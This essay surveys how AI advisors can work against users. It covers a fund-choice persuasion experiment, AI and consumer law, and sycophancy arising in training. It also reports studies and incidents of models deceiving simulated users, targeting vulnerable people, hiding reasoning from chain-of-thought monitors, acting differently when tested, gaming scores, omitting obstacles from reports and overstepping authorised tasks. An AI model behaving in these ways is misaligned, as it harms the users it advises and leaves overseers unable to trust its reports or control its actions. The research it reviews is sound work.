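*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), working paper 12925 of the CESifo research network, reports an online experiment in which participants faced a choice with a right answer. It ran in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants. In each of six periods, each investor received 100 units of play money, worth real pennies at the end, and decided how much to put into an index fund. The investor then saw, for the first time, two providers whose funds tracked the same index but had different fees. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of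 the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

Because the returns are identical, the better provider is the one with the larger value of

(amount invested − fee per purchase) × (1 − final fee)

Someone investing 100 units gets more from B (94 × 0.97 = 91.2) than from A (98 × 0.91 = 89.2), while someone investing 40 gets more from A (34.6) than from B (33.0). A is better below about 67 units and B is better above that. The better provider pays more whatever the market does, so economists call the worse one dominated.

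The advisor was a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Its standing instructions told it to promote either A or B, chosen at random, but suggested no arguments. The same model named the better provider 99% of the time when asked neutrally in 1,000 trial runs, so a lack of ability can't explain the bad advice. In a second version, the researchers presented the chatbot as the bank's own and told investors that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. Other investors chatted with human advisors who were paid on commission. Some of these advisors were ordinary participants, and others said they worked as financial advisors.

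| Advisor | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay human on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The chatbot could raise that share by more than 23 points or cut it by 29, depending on one instruction, and investors most often sent it just one message. Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference. Human advisors on commission did similar harm, but less of it. When they promoted the worse fund, the difference between them and the chatbots was too small to be significant in a group of only 200 investors.

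Investors who would otherwise have chosen well lost the most from bad advice. Among those who put in 67 units or more, 87.7% picked the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one. This group had higher financial literacy and was less afraid of risk, which leads Greubel and colleagues to doubt that financial literacy alone protects investors. The 87.7% may slightly overstate this group's skill, because the common rule of thumb of choosing the lower percentage fee also led large investors to the better fund, provider B's. The same rule led smaller investors to the worse fund. Only 28.1% of them chose well without advice. Chatbots promoting the worse fund lowered that to between 16% and 19%, while chatbots promoting the better fund raised it to between 74% and 86%, a large gain that this group would have missed without AI advice.

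Under the paper's payoff rules, choosing the wrong fund cost someone investing all 100 units only about six pence on average. Some participants may have followed the chatbot because working out the fees was not worth their time, and people with £40,000 might check more carefully. But the result can't be dismissed as an artefact of small stakes, because earlier research cited in the paper found that investors bought dominated funds from commissioned salespeople in real markets.

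### What the law requires of providers

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

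The savings user would struggle to prove all of that. An experiment can show that a chatbot changed the choices of a group, but nobody knows what one customer would have chosen without it. In the fund experiment the worse provider paid a large investor 2.2% less, which on £40,000 would be about £880. It is unclear whether a regulator would call that significant. The Act also counts harm to a group of people, so a bank that did the same to a million customers would be more likely to breach it. A separate rule, Article 50, requires providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI but, as Greubel and colleagues point out, not whose interests the AI serves.

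Consumer law is less demanding about harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding a message's commercial purpose as misleading and bans search results that don't disclose payment for a higher ranking. British law has similar rules, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices in the United States. Secret payment for a place in an assistant's recommendations would probably break all of these rules, though courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as a search result. A provider that promotes its own product faces a looser rule because nobody has paid it to do so. These laws rely mainly on disclosure, so a provider that attaches the right label has usually complied.

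Financial regulation requires more. Under the EU's main investment law, MiFID II, a firm that gives personal investment advice must act in the client's best interests, manage its conflicts of interest and check that a product is suitable, whether the advice comes from a person or a machine. In the United States, an SEC rule requires brokers to consider costs and alternatives, and they can't satisfy it by disclosure alone.

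These duties have gaps when applied to chatbots. MiFID II may not cover a recommendation that names only a service provider, which is more or less what the experiment's chatbot gave. It bans staff incentives to recommend one product when another would suit the client better, but it does not explicitly ban programming a chatbot to do the same. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that the same limit applies. They also propose barring firms from recommending a product if an equivalent one always pays the client at least as much, unless the firm documents a reason specific to that client. This rule would catch the overpriced index fund but miss most other steering, because two books, or two savings accounts with different access rules, are seldom equivalent.

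### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want a general duty in place of these separate rules. A lawyer may not act for a client when her own interests seriously conflict with the client's, unless the client gives informed consent, and for some conflicts even consent is not enough. In 2016 Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argued that online companies holding people's personal information should owe them similar duties, and called such companies information fiduciaries. In 2021 Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies to design tools against the interests of the people who trust them with their data. Neither proposal was aimed specifically at AI advisors, but the reasoning fits an assistant that knows a user's savings, fears and retirement date better than it fits a search engine. In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions*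 (2026), Fabian Herweg similarly says that providers should have to align AI advice with customers' interests and submit to monitoring and audits.

In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the best-known objection to giving companies a duty to their users. They argued that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that if a company earns its money from advertising, a duty to users either conflicts with the business or is too weak to matter. The objection is weaker for a subscription assistant, whose users are its paying customers, though the provider may still want to sell them something else.

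Enforcement is also hard, because a court can't tell a loyal answer from a disloyal one by its wording. An inspector with access to the standing instructions could run the same questions with and without a suspect line and compare the recommendations, as the experimenters did. Fine-tuning is harder to inspect because there may be no earlier version of the model to compare with. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of instructions and behaviour, and a mandatory separation between the part of a system that recommends and the part that sells.

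### Advertising as the price of free access

OpenAI defends advertising on the grounds that most people will never pay. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* quotes Benji Shomair, OpenAI's head of monetisation, as saying that the company's mission "actually requires [us] to build an ad business". The Decoder cites early 2025 estimates that only about 5% of ChatGPT users had a paid subscription. Since chatbots with honest instructions helped the weakest investors most, losing free access would harm people who can't afford a subscription.

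This is a good argument for labelled boxes, which are all OpenAI says it sells beside its answers, but not for an advisor that persuades. In the book experiment, putting sponsored items first barely changed people's choices, while telling the model to persuade nearly tripled sales, so a company that needs more advertising money has a large incentive to move from boxes to persuasion. Digiday reports doubts about whether ChatGPT's ads bring advertisers enough sales, and says that most campaigns now pay by the click or bid for results. Shomair ranks user trust first, user value second and advertiser value last, but that ranking has not yet been tested in a bad year. The burden also falls unevenly, because people on the more expensive plans see no ads, and free users who opt out get fewer messages a day.

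### Whether a label is enough

The label result is the most direct test of whether disclosure protects users. With labels and a warning, sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. Even if the drop is real, it removes only about 15% of the persuading chatbot's advantage over the search page. The labels doubled the rate of correct detection to 35.1% without making people much harder to persuade. The comparison has a weakness, because the unlabelled and labelled versions ran about two weeks apart with different groups of volunteers.

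The defender's better reply is that, because sponsorship was random, a sponsored book was as likely to be enjoyable as any other, so a reader who ignored the label made no mistake. People might take a label more seriously when the sponsored product is worse for them.

The fund experiment partly answers this reply. One fund was worse, and investors knew that the bank stood to gain from their decision, yet they followed its chatbot just as often as the neutral one. But they did not know which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so the warning gave them a reason for suspicion without identifying the fund to suspect. Neither experiment tested a label on the worse product, such as a notice that the bank earns more if the customer buys this fund and that a cheaper equivalent exists. Such a notice might work much better. It would also require the bank to tell the customer about the rival fund, which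 is much more than a "Sponsored" label requires and close to what a duty of loyalty would require.

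## Advisors misaligned by their training

An AI advisor can work against its user's interests even when nobody wants it to, because training does not always teach a model what its developers had in mind. By contrast, a bank that tells its chatbot to promote a fund knows what it has done, and an inspector could find the instruction. The best-documented habit of advisors misaligned by training is flattery.

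### The approval loop

Most chatbots go through three stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of good answers. In preference training, people or another model rate or compare its answers, and the developer adjusts it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. People can rate an answer highly because they like it, even if it is wrong.

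Suppose the woman with £40,000 in savings tells her advisor that she wants to put all of it into a friend's restaurant. The advisor could praise her courage and offer to draft a letter to the friend, or it could remind her that she dislikes risk, retires in six years and could lose everything. She may well click thumbs-up on the first answer, because she is excited and hasn't lost any money yet. The developer gets her rating that day, but any loss would come years later and never enter the training data.

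If many ratings favour agreeable answers, training makes those answers more common, the next version wins approval for more of them, and the cycle repeats. The result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Training on approval may also reward worse behaviour, since people can rate a conversation highly even when it weakens their judgement.

A slight preference among raters can produce a large shift. In a standard idealised model of preference training,

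odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × d)

The odds compare a flattering answer with a frank one, d is how much higher raters score the flattering answer on average, and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model flatters 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and raters score flattery 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. If β is 20, the odds become 0.25 × e², or about 1.85, and the model flatters about 65% of the time. I made these numbers up, and real training includes other signals that push against flattery. But the formula also shows that training multiplies a tendency the model already has. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) reports that Shapira and co-authors reached a similar conclusion, that preference training strengthens the link between agreeing with the user and high ratings where that link already exists.

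### What simulated users taught a chatbot

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained a chatbot on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already behaved safely in almost all of their settings. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the chatbot on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

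| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip, with a booking tool that failed out of the user's sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of travelling |
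| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first every simulated user could be won over this way, which is unrealistic, so the researchers reduced the share to 2% in the therapy setting. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not say that they were gullible. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sound advice.

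Standard tests missed most of this harm. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and when 2% of users were open to manipulation, they did not differ from the scores before training. Mixing in safety examples hardly reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the benchmark scores. When the researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to catch. When the chatbot wrote out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

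The experiments involved no real people and used models that were small by current standards, though the effect also appeared in a 27-billion-parameter model. The researchers concede that the smoking scenario was unrealistic. Commercial developers also use many reward signals, some of which penalise this behaviour. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often deployed assistants manipulate people. They do show that training can lead a model to single out vulnerable users without anyone telling it to look for them.

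### Where the flattery comes from

Researchers used to blame sycophancy mainly on preference training. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that this is at best half right.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each published stage of their training. They used one test of whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, one of whether it echoes the user's opinions, and one of whether it flatters people who ask for personal advice. Averaged over the three models, the sycophancy scores were:

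| Test | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Echoes the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flatters in personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

On personal advice, almost all of the increase came from instruction tuning. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on opinions in OLMo 3, came from a final training stage that rewards checkable answers and doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

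The finding does not entirely rule out the approval loop as a cause. Frontier models wrote much of the example data for instruction tuning, and their developers had already trained them on human preferences, so approval may have influenced the tuning indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that, in all three families, the answers raters chose tended to be more sycophantic than the answers they rejected.

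Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguished deferring to a stated answer from dropping an answer when the user objects, which other studies tend to treat as one behaviour. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far it shifted the models' answers. Models fresh from pre-training already deferred to such claims, and gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable source's. They mostly kept their answers after a bare "I don't think that's right", while every version with further training gave them up more often. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers about as readily as weakly held ones.

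The first behaviour would matter to the savings user if she mentions that her brother thinks the restaurant is a safe bet, and the second would matter if she argues with the advisor's warning. The second seems worse to me, because her displeasure is not evidence about restaurants.

Human raters favour agreement less than a simple account of the problem would suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements on chatbot answers. The share of cases in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that preference was reasonable, because the user was right. But when users made wrong claims about morals or relationships, subjects close to a personal advisor's work, voters on Chatbot Arena,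 an open site where people compare two answers, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. For the same kinds of claims, paid raters in a study designed to collect diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

Models can also learn flattery from the written criteria that developers give to automated judges. The same researchers asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 such values that seemed likely to cause trouble and trained small models on criteria that stressed them. These models wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite criteria. The effect is small, but it shows how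 criteria written for a well-meant value can end up rewarding flattery.

An advisor's knowledge of its user made a larger difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 commercial and open models 3,298 test messages, with and without a one-paragraph profile of each message's invented author. The profile raised the rate at which models wrongly agreed with the user by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and up to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Giving the models a different person's profile had little effect. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question, and the people were synthetic, so the 7 points are not an estimate for real users. The finding is still relevant to personal advisors, because a personal advisor by definition has such a profile.

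The models also wrongly agreed with people who seemed closed to disagreement in 34.2% of cases, compared with 14.0% for people who invited disagreement. The models may therefore be least likely to correct the users who most need it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon reported that it praised nearly every idea they gave it, and VentureBeat (2025) described reports of it supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI itself said the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

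OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

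Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive results, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether users liked the model, and the model's fault was pleasing them too much.

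The company monitored early use over the weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good.

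The episode is the best real-world evidence for the approval loop, but OpenAI made several changes at once and has not published a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. Fortune (2025) also reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's standing instructions from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain some of the flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the magazine it was worrying that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". "Goals" may be a strong word for a habit of flattery, but OpenAI's published rules for its models did forbid flattery.

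### Concealed aims

A more serious possibility is that training leaves an advisor with a hidden objective, an undisclosed aim that shapes its advice. Training can only reinforce what the graders see. If graders score an agent on its report of a task and rarely check the work, a false report of success scores higher than an honest report of failure, as in the simulated bookings. A model might also learn to behave well only where a check seems likely. It would then perform as well on tests as a loyal model, and the difference would appear only in situations that it did not take for tests.

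Developers therefore worry about evaluation awareness, where a model's output shows signs that it has recognised a test. They also read its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, for signs of bad intentions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI also acknowledged in its safety documentation that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show, and that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

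The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra independently and, according to Transformer, found that without writing out any working it could solve maths problems that take a human expert about half an hour. Transformer also reports that Astra can alter its chain of thought to hide incriminating information, and seems more likely to do so when it suspects it is being watched. In one test, researchers told several models to answer one question while writing their reasoning about something else, and only Astra managed it. Because the researchers asked for this behaviour, the test is evidence of Astra's ability but not of a motive.

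OpenAI planned to put the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, and that in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without asking them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to the user.

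Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push past obstacles. If that is the cause, there is no need to assume a secret plan, because training that rewards finished work would push a model towards overstepping and perhaps towards overstating its success. OpenAI has not yet published a cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it will keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. This will help only if its graders can tell honest reports from convincing false ones.

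The successor that OpenAI did release, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a milder form of the same fault. According to its system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

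Yet the same model did best in an independent comparison by the testing firm Gray Swan, which measured how often models gamed a score without doing the task. The Bulgarian news site fakti.bg reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A buyer who saw only this test would conclude that Astra is the most honest of these models. Anthropic rates the misalignment risk of its newest models as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively accepts that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

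Some staff at the two companies are more worried. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) relays an Axios report in which at least 24 sources said that researchers cannot control the most advanced models. One researcher predicted that future models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". Some of the sources have information the public doesn't.

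Nearly all of these findings come from artificial tests or simulations, and most concern agents that write code or carry out long tasks. None of the studies measured whether an assistant gave ordinary users worse advice about money, illness or marriage to serve its own aims. Some real incidents did affect outsiders. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that the company found more than 50 cases of agents posting ChatGPT users' images on photo-sharing websites. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) reports another disclosure from September. The agents overstepped in these incidents, which is a reason to be careful about connecting one to a bank account, but these are not cases of disloyal advice.

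The finding about omitted obstacles is probably the most relevant to the savings user. If she asks her advisor to move the £40,000 and it doesn't report that the bank rejected part of the transfer, she could lose weeks of interest or miss a deadline.

### One model, many users

When millions of people use the same model, one fault reaches all of them at once, which is known as shared-model failure. A dishonest human financial advisor, by contrast, can harm only his own clients. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later wrote of its responsibility to "so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

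Sharing a model does not necessarily raise the average amount of harm, but it changes how the harm is distributed. Suppose a billion people rely on a million human advisors, each with a thousand clients and, independently, a 1% chance of being disloyal. About 10 million people will have a disloyal advisor, and this number will hardly vary. If all billion people instead share one model with a 1% chance of being disloyal, the average is still 10 million, but there is a 99% chance that nobody has a disloyal advisor and a 1% chance that everybody does. A friend's opinion also helps less, because the friend may have asked the same model.

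Rare faults are a different problem. Suppose a billion people each ask one important question a week, and one answer in 100,000 is seriously harmful. The expected number of harmful answers is

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10,000 a week

or about 520,000 a year. Any one user, asking 52 questions a year, has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of getting a harmful answer in that time, so almost everybody would truthfully say that the advisor has never let them down. Testing before release would probably miss the fault too. A developer who checked 10,000 answers would have less than a 10% chance of seeing even one bad one, and would need to check about 300,000 for a 95% chance.

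However, a popular model has a very large number of users who can notice its problems. The GPT-4o update lasted only a few days, and OpenAI argues that real-world use helps it spot problems that its tests miss. A single fix can also reach everyone at once. OpenAI changed the model's instructions for all users in one night, whereas retraining a million human advisors would take much longer.

This argument works well for conspicuous faults. GPT-4o's flattery showed up in a great many conversations, and people could recognise it and share screenshots. If one in a hundred of the people affected by the rare fault noticed and complained, OpenAI would receive 100 complaints a week from a billion users, each about a different question. A fault that affects only the most trusting 2% of users, like the one in the simulated therapy sessions, would reach 20 million people, who would be the least likely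 to complain.

Even sycophancy went unremedied while it was mild. OpenAI says it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" before April 2025, but it withdrew only the glaringly sycophantic version.

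## Why people follow an advisor that works against them

A compromised advisor that only gives advice can't harm its user unless she follows that advice. The woman with £40,000 in savings can refuse, and the investors whom a chatbot persuaded to choose the worse fund could have refused too. Psychologists were studying why people follow faulty machines long before chatbots existed, and they did much of the early work in flight simulators.

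### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid and overlook information that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, such as shutting down a healthy engine because a warning light came on. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. Student volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges, and some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, students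 followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

The students with the computer did worse on these events even though they had more information. Their reliance on it is understandable, because an aid that is nearly always right saves effort only if its user doesn't check everything it does. The savings user could make both errors. She makes a commission error if she buys an overpriced fund because her advisor recommends it, and an omission error if the advisor leaves her bank's fraud warning out of its email summary and she never looks for it. The omission error is probably harder to avoid, since nothing happens to make her suspicious.

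Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, tested commission errors with a language model. They told 15 people that they were trying out a new cybersecurity chatbot and asked them to set up a Windows computer with its help. The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three of five tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or turning off the automatic screen lock. Eight people followed all of the bad advice, four followed some of it and three ignored it.

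People were most suspicious of the bad advice about encryption and screen locks, because it clashed with what they already knew. They generally accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once. The chatbot said one program might catch what another missed, which is wrong but sounds like common sense.

With only 15 participants, the true share who would follow everything could be anywhere from about a quarter to more than three quarters. The set-up also pushed people to obey, because they had no internet access to look anything up and the written tasks asked them to act on the chatbot's advice. The study shows that this can happen to ordinary people with little effort from the attacker, but the result of eight out of 15 can't be used to estimate how often it would happen at home.

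### Advisors that were always right, half right or always wrong

People might still learn from experience to trust an advisor less if it keeps being wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this idea, with four experiments that share the same basic design.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with "an advisor" in a messaging window, and could change their answers afterwards. The advisor was a language model. The researchers had told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

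Over the first four conversations, the advisor built a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Some groups saw the correct answer on the screen after each conversation, and others never did.

| Experiment | Advisor had been always right | Half right | Always wrong |
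| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: unsure of the last answer, correct answers shown | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure of the last answer, correct answers not shown | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure of the last answer and right, correct answers shown | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: sure of the last answer and right, correct answers not shown | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: language model, correct answers shown | 90% | 55% | not tested |
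| 4: human advisor, correct answers shown | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The percentages show how many people adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation. Some would have switched without any persuasion, because they were guessing in the first place. If c is a person's confidence in her first answer, from 0 to 1, Jones and colleagues put the chance of such a switch at

(1 − c) / 2

Someone who has no idea switches half the time, and someone who is certain never does. This implies a switching rate of about 40% in Experiment 1, which used the question each person felt least sure about, and less than 3% in Experiment 3, which used the question each person was most confidently right about.

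The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned from experience and followed the always-right advisor far more than the always-wrong one. But an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row, with the correct answer shown on screen each time, still persuaded 61% of people, well above the 40% expected by chance. Conversations averaged just over a minute. Across the three groups, people's confidence in their answer to the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share who got it right went from 51% to 47%.

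Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students but never showed them the correct answers. This time, an advisor that had given four wrong answers was as persuasive as one that had given four right ones.

Because these experiments took place at different times, they might have attracted different kinds of students. Experiment 3 removed that problem by randomly deciding which of its 420 students saw the correct answers. It was also a harder test for the advisor, which had to argue people out of a correct answer in which they had 95% confidence on average. People who had seen the correct answers followed the always-right advisor 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. Without that feedback, the always-wrong advisor still persuaded 48% and the always-right advisor persuaded 38%. That difference could be due to chance, so it does not show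 that being wrong makes an advisor more convincing.

People resisted the advisor more often when it argued for a falsehood. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when participants who received no feedback disagreed with the advisor, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was arguing for a falsehood. Many people therefore kept a correct answer but trusted the advisor just as much on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were confident enough to keep their own view but not to decide that the advisor was unreliable.

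People's stated trust in the advisor also differed from their reliance on it, this time in the more dangerous direction. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong advisor scored 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of people still took its final answer.

Participants also struggled to tell a mistaken advisor from a dishonest one. At the end of Experiment 1, the researchers asked them how likely it was that the advisor's false statements were errors, and how likely that somebody had instructed it to mislead them. For the always-wrong advisor, the average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although it had been instructed to mislead them. The distinction matters because if an advisor is bad at arithmetic, a user can check its sums and keep using it for other things, but if somebody has told it to sell her a fund, she should stop using it for financial advice altogether.

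The savings user would get much poorer feedback than someone who is shown the correct answer on a screen. She may not learn for years that a fund has done badly, and she can then blame the market. On some advice she will get no feedback. If the advisor tells her to leave a relationship and she does, she will not find out how her life would have gone if she had stayed. Her position is therefore closer to Experiment 2 than to Experiment 1.

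### Compared with a human advisor

In Experiment 4, 263 adults recruited online made decisions with an advisor that was either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers told both kinds of advisor to argue for a given answer. They did not tell the decision-makers which kind they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly. Everyone saw the correct answers.

Over all five conversations, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The model already led in first conversations, before either advisor had a record. When the two sides disagreed in those conversations, the model won 83% of the time and the human 50%. Trust in the model started high and rose only a little with a perfect record, and people learned mostly from seeing the model fail.

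The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the human advisors were strangers with no special knowledge, and 48% of the time the researchers had assigned them an answer they had themselves rejected. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, including the claim that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". A qualified financial adviser would do better. In the fund experiment, professionals on commission steered people to the worse fund almost as effectively as the chatbots did.

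Being right helped the human advisors more than it helped the model. In the final conversation, humans won 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. The model won 78% and 63% of the time, respectively, a gap that may be due to chance. Human advisors did especially badly when they had to defend something they believed to be false. A model does not seem to have this handicap, so people lose one of the small signs that help them notice a human liar.

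### Who resisted

Participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were somewhat more accurate on their own, but they were no harder to persuade. This fits the fund experiment, where the investors who would have chosen well without advice lost the most.

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, resisted best. Someone one standard deviation above average on this trait was about 4 percentage points less likely to give in, which is a small difference. Jones and colleagues think that finding the flaw in a fluent, detailed argument takes some effort, and that people who dislike the effort accept the argument.

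Confidence protected people from persuasion mainly when they were right. Among people with the correct answer, the model's estimated success at persuading them fell from 82% for those who were 50% confident to 60% for those who were 90% confident. Among people with the wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%. But participants gave only 21% of their answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. People also usually ask an advisor about things they are unsure of, where this protection is weakest.

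### The means of steering

An advisor can also work against its user by influencing what she looks at and how she feels about it, which is subtler than arguing for a plainly wrong answer. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues studied this kind of influence with 233 people. Each person worked through three imaginary situations about either money or emotional problems, and each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful financial options included excessive purchases and products that create dependence, and the harmful emotional ones were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. People rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and rated them again.

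One group's assistant simply tried to help. A second group's assistant had the hidden objective of moving the person towards a particular harmful option. A third group's assistant had the same objective plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| Outcome | Neutral assistant | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
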